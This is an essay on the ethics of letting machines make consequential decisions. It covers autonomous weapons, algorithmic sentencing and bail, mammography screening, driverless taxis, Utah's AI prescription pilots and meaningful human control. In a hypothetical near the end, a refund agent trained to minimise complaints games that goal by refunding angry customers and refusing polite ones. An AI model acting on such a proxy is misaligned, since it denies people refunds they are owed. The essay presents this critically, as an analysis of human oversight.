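Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, gives a different account of what machines lack in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He takes up the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with computers is that they don't give a damn. Smith calls what machines do *reckoning*, which covers calculation and pattern detection, and he thinks they can do it extremely well. He uses *judgement* to mean deliberation by someone who is committed to getting the world right and to acting responsibly in it.

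Smith argues that a system cannot distinguish the world from its own representation of it unless it matters to the system which one is right. Suppose a patient died last week but her file is out of date, so the hospital's scheduling program books her for an operation. The program has handled the file correctly. A clerk who recognised the name would be horrified, because she cares about the patient the file describes.

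The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* applies a similar thought to ethics. It argues that people know torture is wrong partly because they have felt pain, while a computer might know this only superficially. The essay objects to computers making moral decisions because their decisions are fundamentally different in nature from people's, and does not predict that they will be morally worse.

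Smith's view is partly a prediction. If a clerk checks the file out of concern for the patient, a system without that concern will fail in unusual cases that nobody anticipated. That is a good reason for caution, but a machine that handled unusual cases as well as the best clerk would prove the prediction wrong. Smith claims that existing approaches do not lead to judgement, but does not rule out that a machine could have it.

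He is also concerned that people who rely on reckoning will come to expect no more than that from each other. A hospital that measures its doctors by how often they agree with the software may eventually have doctors who consult nothing else. This could happen even with excellent software. The concern is about the habits of people and institutions, so assessing it requires evidence about how doctors behave after years of using such systems.

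### Owed an argument

People can usually demand reasons from those who hold power over them. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher discusses how government by algorithm, which he calls *algocracy*, can make this demand pointless. He adapts the political philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, which is that even if some people know best, others can reasonably reject their authority when they have no way to tell who does. Danaher argues that a procedure for public decisions is legitimate only if the people it governs can understand it and take part in it, and that algorithms may produce better decisions while preventing both.

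Suppose a council has to close one of its six primary schools, and a program picks Hill Road after weighing travel times, building costs and birth forecasts. Suppose also that this is the best choice. When the parents ask why the program chose their school, an official tells them that the model considered several hundred factors and that no one can say which of them mattered. If she had said that the roof needs replacing, they could have hired a surveyor to check and challenged her if she was wrong. Her actual answer gives them nothing to dispute, so the council can ignore them.

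This complaint doesn't depend on the program making mistakes. But it is about opaque power, which people exercise too. Juries in many countries, for example, send defendants to prison without giving reasons. And much of the complaint would disappear if a program could report what had actually determined its choice, in terms the parents could follow.

The parents would still want someone to argue with who could be persuaded. An official could be that person if she understood the program's reasons, accepted them as her own and had the power to change the decision. The argument therefore supports having a person who can defend the decision and reverse it, but it gives no obvious reason why she must also work out which school to close. Danaher is pessimistic about such arrangements, because officials may be no more able to follow a complex system than the parents are.

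### Death and sentencing by machine

Many critics object mainly to the indignity of being subject to a machine's decision. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations human rights investigator, argued in a report on lethal robots that "machines lack morality and mortality" and should therefore not have powers of life and death over people. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018), which quotes him but defends such weapons, grants that arguments like this have a strong intuitive appeal.

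It is hard to say what the indignity of being killed by a machine is. An artillery crew that fires at a grid reference 20 kilometres away knows nothing about the people there. It pays them no more attention than a robot would, and possibly less, since a robot would at least examine its target. A soldier might well prefer to face a machine that can recognise a white flag rather than distant artillery.

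Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, take this objection seriously and ask whether worries about autonomous weapons also apply to long-distance weapons that people guide. They propose that soldiers have a kind of contract with each other. Each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand the value of the life they are taking. An army that sends a machine breaks this contract, but a distant gunner does not. This explains why the gunner is different, but relies on terms no soldier ever agreed to. If soldiers could negotiate such a contract, they might care more about how many of them would die under it.

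In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow starts from the idea that even enemies in war must treat each other as persons, which requires some relationship between the killer and the person killed. A gunner has a very thin relationship of this kind, because he or his commander has decided to attack the people at that place. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon has decided only to attack whoever the weapon selects. Sparrow concedes that the foundations of this argument are weaker than critics of such weapons have sometimes claimed, but he thinks they are strong enough to support a ban. The difference seems real, but it is a matter of degree. A commander who sends a weapon to one compound for ten minutes has decided nearly as much about whom to kill as one who orders a barrage.

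Susienka makes a similar case about courts and hospitals, where nobody is in a hurry and the people involved already have duties to each other. She argues that a defendant is owed what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called *recognition respect*, the respect due to people simply as persons. To give it, a judge has to "bear the moral weight" of the sentence, which means endorsing it for this particular defendant, knowing what it will do to his life. A judge who just reads out a program's result does not do this, even if every expert agrees that the result is correct.

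One of her supporting arguments is that the program would judge the defendant by statistics about people like him, when he deserves a judgement about his own case. Her further claim that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability is too strong. A patient deciding whether to have an operation has good reason to ask how many people survive it, and a doctor who refused to tell her because she is an individual would not be helping her.

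Bureaucracy poses the same problem for Susienka that artillery poses for critics of autonomous weapons. A judge with forty cases in a morning may set each sentence from a table of guidelines and forget each defendant by the next case. Susienka can answer that this judge fails in a duty that a machine could never have. But a defendant benefits from the duty only when the judge performs it. If most judges in his city don't, replacing them with machines would deprive him of little respect and might get him a fairer sentence.

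A program could propose a sentence, and a judge could study it, decide whether she agrees, and explain it to the defendant in person. Susienka doubts that this would protect the defendant, because psychological and institutional pressures would make judges reluctant to disagree with the program. If those pressures are the problem, the objection is to badly designed courts, and giving judges enough time and independence would largely answer it.

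She has another argument that does not depend on how the defendant feels or fares. Judges who have to impose a harsh law on people may come to think that the law is wrong, and citizens who take part in such decisions, such as jurors, keep asking whether their laws are just. A program that applied the law exactly as the best judge would might leave a society with nobody who regularly has to face the effects of its laws. This argument is less dramatic than one about an affront to dignity, but it is easier to defend, because the loss would remain even if every decision were right.

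### Harm without a duty

In a detailed account published in 2023, the philosopher Linda Eggert calls harm *autonomised* when an algorithm decides whether to harm someone, and whom, as the result of an earlier decision by people. She begins with a puzzle about rights. One person's right not to be harmed usually corresponds to somebody else's duty not to harm them, but a self-driving car has no duties. If one kills a pedestrian, and everyone who built and used it was careful, it is not clear that anybody has violated the pedestrian's right to life.

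One answer is that the pedestrian was unlucky, as if a landslide had killed her. Eggert finds this inadequate because the pedestrian seems to have a claim to redress that landslide victims do not. Another answer is that a thing can violate rights without having duties, but then a falling boulder could violate rights too. Engineers could also program the car to behave as if it had duties. Eggert objects that the car would still lack what she calls *moral receptiveness*, which includes noticing that something is morally important, reasoning about how it bears on a new situation, and wanting to get the answer right.

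Eggert argues that people owe it to each other to entrust moral decisions only to agents capable of wanting to do the right thing, and that this is why nobody would appoint a psychopath as a judge. The comparison has the same weakness as the sociopathic soldier, since most people would also expect the psychopath to be a bad judge. She does not extend the requirement to tasks such as sorting recycling, and she leaves open exactly where moral receptiveness begins to matter.

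Handing a decision to a machine might change which actions are wrong. In a well-known thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Many philosophers think pushing him is wrong partly because whoever pushes him uses him as a mere means. A robot has no intentions in the ordinary sense, so perhaps it would not be using him that way. It would then seem permissible for the robot to do what no person may do, and people could get round a moral prohibition by building a machine. Eggert suggests avoiding this by starting from the man's rights, which do not depend on who pushes him. One could add that whoever puts the robot on the bridge does have intentions, and is using the man through the robot.

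Eggert also thinks it would be fetishistic to prefer more harm just so that there are wrongdoers to make amends for it. Her arguments therefore have about as much force as the one about right reasons. They count against handing decisions about harm to machines, but a large enough reduction in harm could outweigh them.

### What people's aversion can show

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, reports nine studies in which participants preferred that people, rather than machines, make decisions about driving, law, medicine and war. The preference remained when the machine's decision turned out well, so participants were not simply expecting bad results. It was statistically linked to the belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Bigman and Gray also tried to reduce the aversion by limiting the machine to an advisory role,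 or by making it seem more expert or more capable of experience. Some of these changes helped, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

People sometimes rate moral judgements by language models above those by humans. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults pairs of moral evaluations, one by a person and one by the model GPT-4, without telling them which was which. Participants rated the model's higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. In a 2025 study that Gray co-authored, Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral and more thoughtful than that of The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025), however, found that people trusted moral advisers less when they believed them to be artificial, even if the advice was the same.

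These results are compatible, because people can admire a piece of moral reasoning and still not want its author to have power over them, just as someone may enjoy a newspaper column without wanting the columnist to decide who gets custody of her children. GPT-4's fluent prose may also have raised its ratings. None of the participants in these experiments was facing prison or an operation, so the results are weak evidence of what people would choose if a machine offered them better odds.

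Surveys cannot show that it is wrong for machines to make moral decisions, since large majorities have been mistaken about what is wrong before. They can, however, suggest why people think it is wrong. If people object because they believe machines cannot feel, the objection depends on that belief and on the assumption that a good decision requires feeling. Philosophers who appeal to a widespread sense that something is wrong should therefore not count that sense as additional evidence for their explanation of it.

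Attitudes can still matter morally because they affect what an action expresses. Sparrow argues that using killer robots would express disrespect because so many people find the idea revolting. An action's meaning depends partly on convention, as with spitting on a grave, and an army that knows the convention can't plausibly claim to mean nothing by ignoring it. A court would be in a similar position if it imposed machine sentences on defendants who regarded them as an insult. But this reason is only temporary, because conventions change, and people who grow up with such courts may see no insult in them. Widespread revulsion also doesn't always deserve this respect. Many people were once revolted by marriages between black and white Americans, and that was no reason to forbid them.

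## The view that machines should decide where they decide better

Someone can accept that a machine's decision lacks something valuable and still want the machine to decide where it makes fewer harmful mistakes than people do. In those cases, keeping a person in charge would mean that some people die or go to jail unnecessarily.

Suppose people make N decisions of some kind each year and cause serious harm in a fraction h of them, while a machine would cause it in a fraction m. Leaving the decisions to people then results in N(h − m) more victims a year than using the machine. With a million decisions, h = 0.3% and m = 0.1%, that is 2,000 more people. The machine would still harm 1,000, some of whom might have been safe with a human. But the average risk would fall to a third, and most people would presumably choose the machine if they didn't know in advance who would be hurt.

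The argument covers one kind of decision at a time, and only where somebody has measured h and m. It also compares the machine with the people who actually make the decision, some of whom are tired or badly trained, whereas critics often have the best human in mind. (A person advised by a machine is another rival, and how well the two do together is a separate question.)

### Formulas against experts

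Psychologists were comparing experts with simple formulas long before large neural networks existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of predictions, such as whether a prisoner on parole would offend again. The studies compared experts who weighed the information in their heads with formulas that gave fixed weights to facts such as age and previous convictions. The formulas did about as well as the experts, or better, in all but one of the studies.

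William Grove and colleagues (2000) repeated the comparison between formulas and experts across 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. Depending on how they counted, the formula was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, and more experienced experts did not close the gap. This is a more modest result than enthusiasts sometimes suggest, since the two performed about equally well in roughly half the studies. But a formula that only matches the experts is still much cheaper to use. A bigger limitation is that overall accuracy gives a missed tumour and a false alarm the same weight, even though they matter differently to patients.

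Meehl also described the classic case for ignoring a formula. The formula predicts, with 90% probability, that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he broke his leg this morning. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly bet against the formula. Nobody could have designed the formula to account for broken legs, because hardly any professors in the data had one, and countless other rare facts would matter just as much. A machine that does well on average can therefore still be badly wrong in cases that any sensible person would get right.

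Meehl's answer was that experts see too many broken legs. Suppose an expert overrules this formula whenever she thinks she has found an exception, and that a fraction b of her exceptions are real. She is right in all the real ones and in 10% of the others, while the formula is right in 90% of the others. She does better than the formula only if

b + 0.1(1 − b) > 0.9(1 − b),

which means that b has to be above about 44%. An expert whose exceptions are real one time in four makes the predictions worse, even though she can point to several impressive successes. The numbers change if the exceptions are much more serious than the ordinary cases. A doctor who overrules a program four times to prevent one death may be doing exactly what she should.

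### Scatter between judges

Formulas also do well because they are consistent. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the title word for variation in people's judgements of similar cases. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan finds it in the American courts, where judges differ widely in how they treat the same type of defendant, and a single judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. When an insurance company had its underwriters price the same risks independently, the typical difference between two of them was 55%, while its executives had expected closer to 10%.

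Noise is different from bias. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too many is biased, while one that shows a different weight each time you step on it is noisy. The two add up in a simple way if one measures error by its average square:

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose the right sentence for a particular burglary is 24 months. Judges give 24 months on average, but with a standard deviation of 12 months, so their mean squared error is 144. A formula that gives every such burglar 30 months has a bias of 6 months and no noise, so its mean squared error is 36. The formula is too harsh on everybody but still much closer to the right sentence overall. The judges' errors cancel out in the average, but that doesn't help a burglar who gets 36 months when another judge gave somebody 12.

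The case against noise is weaker when human decisions vary because of facts missing from the file. Two burglars who look alike on paper may get different sentences because one judge learned of something like a broken leg. Some machines are also inconsistent. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may give different answers to the same question.

### Bail in New York

Judges in New York City decide whether defendants may go home while they await trial. State law told them to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, which makes the decision unusually easy to treat as a prediction. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017; final journal version 2018) tested whether a program could predict this risk better than judges, using records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013.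 Their program combined many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It used defendants' ages, charges and criminal records, but not their race or sex, and the researchers tested it on cases it had not learned from.

In the simulation, the program could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

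However, no record shows whether a defendant whom a judge jailed would have returned to court if the program had released him. To get the main figures, the researchers assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with the same recorded characteristics. This assumption is wrong if the judges noticed something unrecorded in the courtroom, such as a family that had come to support the defendant.

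The researchers compared the program's choices with those of stricter judges. They could do this because some judges are more lenient than others, and chance largely determines which defendants each judge gets. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a stricter one releases 800 of a similar 1,000. The program can pick the riskiest 100 of the lenient judge's 900 and hypothetically jail them. The other 800 were actually released, so their behaviour is on record and can be compared with that of the stricter judge's 800. The program's choices led to better results. This shows that the program is better at choosing whom else to jail, but it can't show that the people the program would free would come back to court.

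A second worry is that the program may predict the wrong outcome. Judges may care more about violence than about missed court dates, or may hesitate to jail a mother with small children at home. Some of their apparent mistakes would then be correct decisions based on something the program does not predict. The simulated gains held for every category of crime, including violent crime, which addresses the concern about violence but not the one about family circumstances. The records also count arrests rather than offences, and police do not catch all offenders equally often.

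Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a program to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. They concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were a signal, and that this is a key problem. "Noise" here means features of a case that predict nothing, perhaps a defendant's manner in court, though a judge who reacts to them will also produce the scatter that Kahneman and his co-authors describe. All of these gains are simulated, since no judge gave up a decision. The study is therefore good evidence that judges predict poorly, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a court used the program.

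### A second reader in Sweden

Breast screening offers better evidence, because researchers have let a machine take over part of the work in a large randomised trial. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read every scan. In the MASAI trial, a program first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 women were screened this way and 52,872 had the usual double reading.

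*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) examines interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one, and which include cancers that a screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with the AI program and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or about 82 women against 93 (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026). This difference is small enough to be due to chance. The trial achieved its aim of showing that screening with the program was not appreciably worse than screening without it.

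The choice of target matters here too. Earlier results from the same trial, summarised in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, showed 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading for radiologists. But some tumours would never have caused any trouble, and finding those only leads to needless treatment. Interval cancers are a better measure because they did show up later. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

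The program removed the second radiologist's judgement from most scans, but a first radiologist still read every scan. The trial therefore supports dropping the second reader, whom a hospital could better use elsewhere, but it does not support dropping both.

### Taxis and the average driver

Driverless taxis remove much more human judgement. A passenger picks the destination, and people at the company decide when the software is safe enough to release and which streets it may use. Remote staff can advise a car that is stuck, but the software decides when to brake for a child.

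Waymo, which runs such taxis in several American cities, reports that they drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3 instead of 58). They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. On these figures, a city that insisted on human drivers would accept several hundred more injury crashes over that distance.

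Waymo's figures compare its taxis with all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, on the same kinds of road, and are adjusted for the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most. The human group includes drunk drivers and people reading their phones. That makes it the right comparison for judging whether the streets have become safer, but too easy a test of whether the software drives better than a sober professional. Waymo acknowledges that nobody has public data good enough for a comparison with taxi drivers. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. These are a company's figures about its own product, though the crash reports are public and the method has been peer-reviewed. Deaths alone are still too few to compare. The American rate for human drivers is very roughly one death per 80 million miles, so one would expect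 only three or four over the distance these figures cover.

Averages hide a good deal of variation. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human rate, while those in which one car ran into the back of another were only 48% below it. (The figures ignore fault, so many of the latter may be people driving into a Waymo.)

Machines that run the same software can also repeat each other's mistakes. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an odd angle, and both cars wrongly predicted where it would go. A second human driver might have made that mistake too, but the second car was more likely to because it had the same software as the first.

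If 10,000 people each make one decision with a 1% chance of error, they will make about 100 mistakes, and almost certainly between 60 and 140. If 10,000 copies of a program face the same situation and there is a 1% chance that the program gets it wrong, the expected number of mistakes is also 100, but the actual number will be either none or 10,000. A hospital could cope with 100 wrong doses spread over a year, but might not cope with 10,000 in a night. A second opinion from another copy is also worthless. If two independent radiologists each miss 20% of tumours, they will both miss only 4% of them, whereas two copies of one program will miss the same 20%.

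Sharing one program among many cars also has an advantage, because a company can correct every copy at once. Waymo changed its software after the two collisions, whereas nobody can update all human drivers overnight. Sharing a program is therefore safer when mistakes happen one at a time and someone notices them quickly. A low average error rate is much less reassuring when the mistakes can all happen before anyone notices.

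### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Since January 2026, Utah has been testing whether an AI system made by the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the system authorise 30, 60 or 90 more days of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. The system may not start a new treatment or change an existing one. The company argues that requiring a doctor's decision also harms patients, because people who run out of tablets and cannot reach a doctor often stop taking them.

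Prescribing without a doctor is so far only the plan for the pilot, though reports often describe it as already happening. As late as October, a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Origo. In the next phase the company will check 10% of cases, and later it will take random samples, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, adds that doctors must first have verified 250 renewals in each class of drug.

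Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the first five months, the system recommended about 720 renewals out of every 1,000 requests, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of them. For the other 65 or so, the doctor wanted more information first. A second doctor reviewed these cases and thought most of the renewals were fine, so at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The system passed the remaining 280 requests to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of these referrals too cautious.

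The second doctors' disagreement shows how much doctors' judgements vary, so some of the 65 objections probably reflect the reviewer more than the machine. But the 97% figure is also generous, because a second doctor could overturn the first one's objections, while nobody seems to have looked for mistakes in the recommendations the first doctor approved. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. Whether patients stay healthy also matters more than whether doctors agree with the machine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefit.

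Cases like Meehl's broken leg are common in medicine. A patient may answer every question honestly and not know that last week's blood test showed failing kidneys. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the system should need access to patients' existing health records, and compared this with what doctors usually know when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because a busy doctor may not open the file either, but she has the option, unlike a system without access.

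In April 2026, Utah's medical board asked for the immediate suspension of the AI prescription pilot. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the board considered renewals a task for licensed practitioners. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, saying that a licensed physician reviews every refill. This was a good defence of the first phase, but it does not apply to a later phase in which doctors no longer review every refill.

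The later phases would remove a doctor's judgement about whether this patient should go on taking this drug. The original doctor's decision to prescribe it would remain, as would the choice of which drugs are on the list. A second Utah pilot goes further and lets an AI system from Nolla Health write first prescriptions, for eight acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions beforehand and the next 400 patients' afterwards, and then spot-check at least 10% a month. Checking afterwards seems reasonable for a cream whose likely worst effect is a rash, but with a drug that can stop someone's heart, the doctor would often find the mistake too late.

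### Arkin's better soldier

The roboticist Ronald Arkin extended the argument to war in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He thought robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though he did not claim they would make no mistakes. He considered soldiers' own compliance poor, and cited a 2006 American army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians, and fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect.

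A robot doesn't panic or seek revenge. More importantly, a soldier who sees a man reach into his coat may have to shoot first to survive, while an army can risk losing a robot by having it wait to see whether the man draws a gun or a phone. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a separate piece of software that checks each attack before the weapon fires. It blocks the attack if any rule from the laws of war or the weapon's orders forbids it, or if no order requires it. In this design, people still decide which rules and orders to give the weapon, but no soldier decides whether to fire.

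The governor can apply a rule only to what the weapon has recognised. A ban on shooting people who surrender protects nobody if the software fails to recognise a white flag, and critics such as Sparrow doubt that machines can recognise such things. Arkin's proposal also lacks the kind of evidence available for taxis. Nobody publishes unlawful killings per thousand attacks, and often the only people who could count them belong to the army that fired. An army also learns little about the people it was right to spare, much as New York learned nothing about the defendants it jailed. And soldiers sometimes refuse to massacre civilians, whereas a government that wanted a massacre could change the rules in every robot at once. Arkin's claim is conditional, and he has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they can meet his standard. Those who accept the argument from victims should accept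 this condition too, because without evidence that m is lower than h they have no reason to prefer the machine.

### Choices that leave a stain

Danaher, who earlier warned about a gap in retribution, argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that responsibility gaps can be welcome in decisions where every option violates a serious moral claim. If two patients need the last ventilator, for example, a doctor has to choose one and the other dies. The doctor may feel guilty for years despite having done nothing wrong.

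Danaher thinks people can deal with such choices in several ways, each with a drawback. They can pretend there was a right answer all along, which is dishonest. They can accept responsibility and live with the guilt, or they can delegate the choice. If Dr Okafor delegates it to a colleague, the colleague feels the guilt instead. If she delegates it to a machine that is not responsible for anything, perhaps nobody has to feel guilty, and the responsibility gap that worried Matthias is then a benefit.

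This reason for delegating differs from the one in the bail and taxi cases. If the two claims on the ventilator really are equal, the machine cannot choose better than Dr Okafor, and the only gain is that she is spared the choice. A coin toss would spare her just as well and cost much less. If the hospital wants a more sophisticated method, somebody has to decide whether a patient's age matters more than the chance of recovery, and that person then makes the tragic choice. A committee may find it easier to make in advance than a doctor would at three in the morning, with both families waiting. But the family of the patient who dies will still want to know why, and the committee should be prepared to tell them.

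## The view that machines may act under meaningful human control

Some philosophers and engineers think a machine may make thousands of decisions that nobody approves one by one, as long as people keep *meaningful human control* over it. This means control that links the machine's behaviour to human reasons and to a person who can answer for it. A head chef has similar control over her kitchen. Other people cook most of the food, but she writes the menu, trains the cooks, tastes the sauces and apologises to the customer when a dish is bad.

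### More than a button

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 called for such control over every individual attack. The British government had promised that people would always control its weapons. But in a 2011 paper, the Ministry of Defence described a drone that finds a target and reports it to a person, who authorises the attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire on the basis of its own sensors, and thought this could be legal.

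Article 36 argued that setting some limits on a weapon's mission is not enough control, since somebody always does that. It wanted the people responsible for an attack to have adequate information about the target area, why the weapon had picked out a particular object, and the likely effects. It also wanted a person to have to do something to start the attack, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack to be accountable for the outcome.

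Pressing a button is doing something, but it meets only one of these demands. Suppose a light comes on whenever a computer has found a target, and an officer who can't see the target always presses "fire". If the army replaced her with a wire, the same people would die. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for diplomats, Roff and Moyes take it as a premise that someone who just presses the button when a computer prompts her, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", has no control in a substantive sense.

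An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) proposes judging control by how mindfully a person exercises it. For example, a weapon's interface could require an officer to check through other sources that no civilians are nearby before she can approve an attack. That would help an officer who might otherwise approve attacks without thinking, but not one who has no other source to consult.

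Meaningful control may not require a person to pull the trigger each time. According to an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the idea was always about processes and rules that people create and govern, never about direct physical control. This is closer to the 2013 paper than it may seem, because Article 36 accepted that one attack can include several targets. But people soon began using the phrase without the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, pointed out that it could then refer to control over a whole weapon system, its critical functions or a single attack. Governments could therefore agree on the phrase without agreeing on what people must control.

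### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define meaningful human control precisely. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of *guidance control*, the control people need over their own actions to be responsible for them. Guidance control depends on the process in the person that leads to the action, and doesn't require a power to escape the causes of one's behaviour.

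This process must be moderately responsive to reasons. If there were a strong reason to act differently, the process would lead the person to recognise it and act on it in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see someone collapse in the street and recognise that he has a reason to help, yet be unable to act on it because he cannot leave the house.

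The process must also be the person's own. Roughly, she has to see that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her morally because of it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the toss her own method and can't blame the coin for the result. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons perfectly well, but the process isn't her own because the reasons are somebody else's.

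Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. They then turn Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements into conditions on the machine and the people around it.

*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. For a system that can do x, the condition is roughly:

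- if the relevant reasons favoured doing x, the system would do x;
- if they did not favour it, the system would not do x.

Good past results are not enough. In one example, a program distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but only by detecting snow, since most of the wolves were standing in it. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame her for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to steer by the time he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink when he knew he would drive.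 With a machine, responsibility may trace back to a different person, such as an engineer who designed the controls badly.

Both conditions are necessary for meaningful control, but meeting them doesn't make a system good. A commander might know that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and use it anyway to gain an advantage. She understands the weapon, and its behavior matches her intentions and her reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that she has meaningful control and is plainly culpable.

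### Three refund agents

Suppose an online shop for kitchen appliances receives 400 refund requests a day and gives them to an AI agent. Marta, who runs customer service, wants people with faulty goods to get their money back quickly and fraudsters to get nothing.

In the first design, the agent reads each message, checks the order and pays refunds of up to €100. Before the launch, Marta tested it on several hundred old requests, changing details to see whether the outcome changed as it should. It often misjudged photographs of cracked glass, so those requests go to her staff, as do requests for larger sums and any that mention an injury. When a batch of kettles turns out to overheat, she adds an instruction, and the agent begins refunding them without asking customers to post them back. She reads fifty cases a week and knows that she will have to answer for mistakes. This design meets both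 conditions, even though nobody approves the ordinary refunds.

In the second design, the shop's developers have trained the agent to keep complaints low, and it has learned to refund customers who write angrily and refuse those who write politely. Most people with a broken kettle are angry, so the monthly figures look fine. But a polite customer with a broken kettle gets nothing, though she would have got a refund if she had threatened to leave a bad review. This design fails tracking because the agent responds to tone, much as the other program responded to snow. It still passes tracing, since Marta knows she is responsible for the refunds and could have found the problem by rewriting a few messages.

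In the third design, the shop has bought an agent that handles English requests just as Marta would, and all the shop's requests are in English. The supplier's engineers know that the agent is unreliable in other languages, but they regard refunds as the shop's business. Marta's successor, Paul, knows that refunds are his responsibility, but he thinks the agent works in any language, and the contract forbids him to test it. Every refund so far has been correct, but the design fails tracing because no single person both understands the agent's limits and feels responsible for its refunds. If the shop starts selling in Poland, Paul will see no reason to keep the agent from handling requests in Polish. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

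### Whose reasons count?

Marta wants to keep her customers, the finance director wants to pay out less, and a customer wants the €60 that consumer law may entitle her to. The agent can't follow all these reasons when they conflict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, so those reasons could belong to a designer or a legislator as well as to the user. They think a self-driving car, for instance, should obey society's traffic rules, but possibly not a driver's personal interpretation of them.

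They accept that whose reasons are relevant is a moral question, which seems right. But this means two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful control. If Marta discovered that the second agent rewards anger and kept it because it saved money, the agent would begin to track her reasons, though not the ones the law or her customers would want it to.

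The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track reasons that really count in favour of an action, rather than whatever motivates someone. This rules out Marta's greed, but on some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, a good reason for one person is a good reason for everybody. The customer's loss is then as much a reason for the engineer as for Marta, so nobody can tell who is responsible from the fact that the agent tracks it. The simplest solution is to leave responsibility to the tracing condition. That also fits the third refund agent, whose decisions were all correct.

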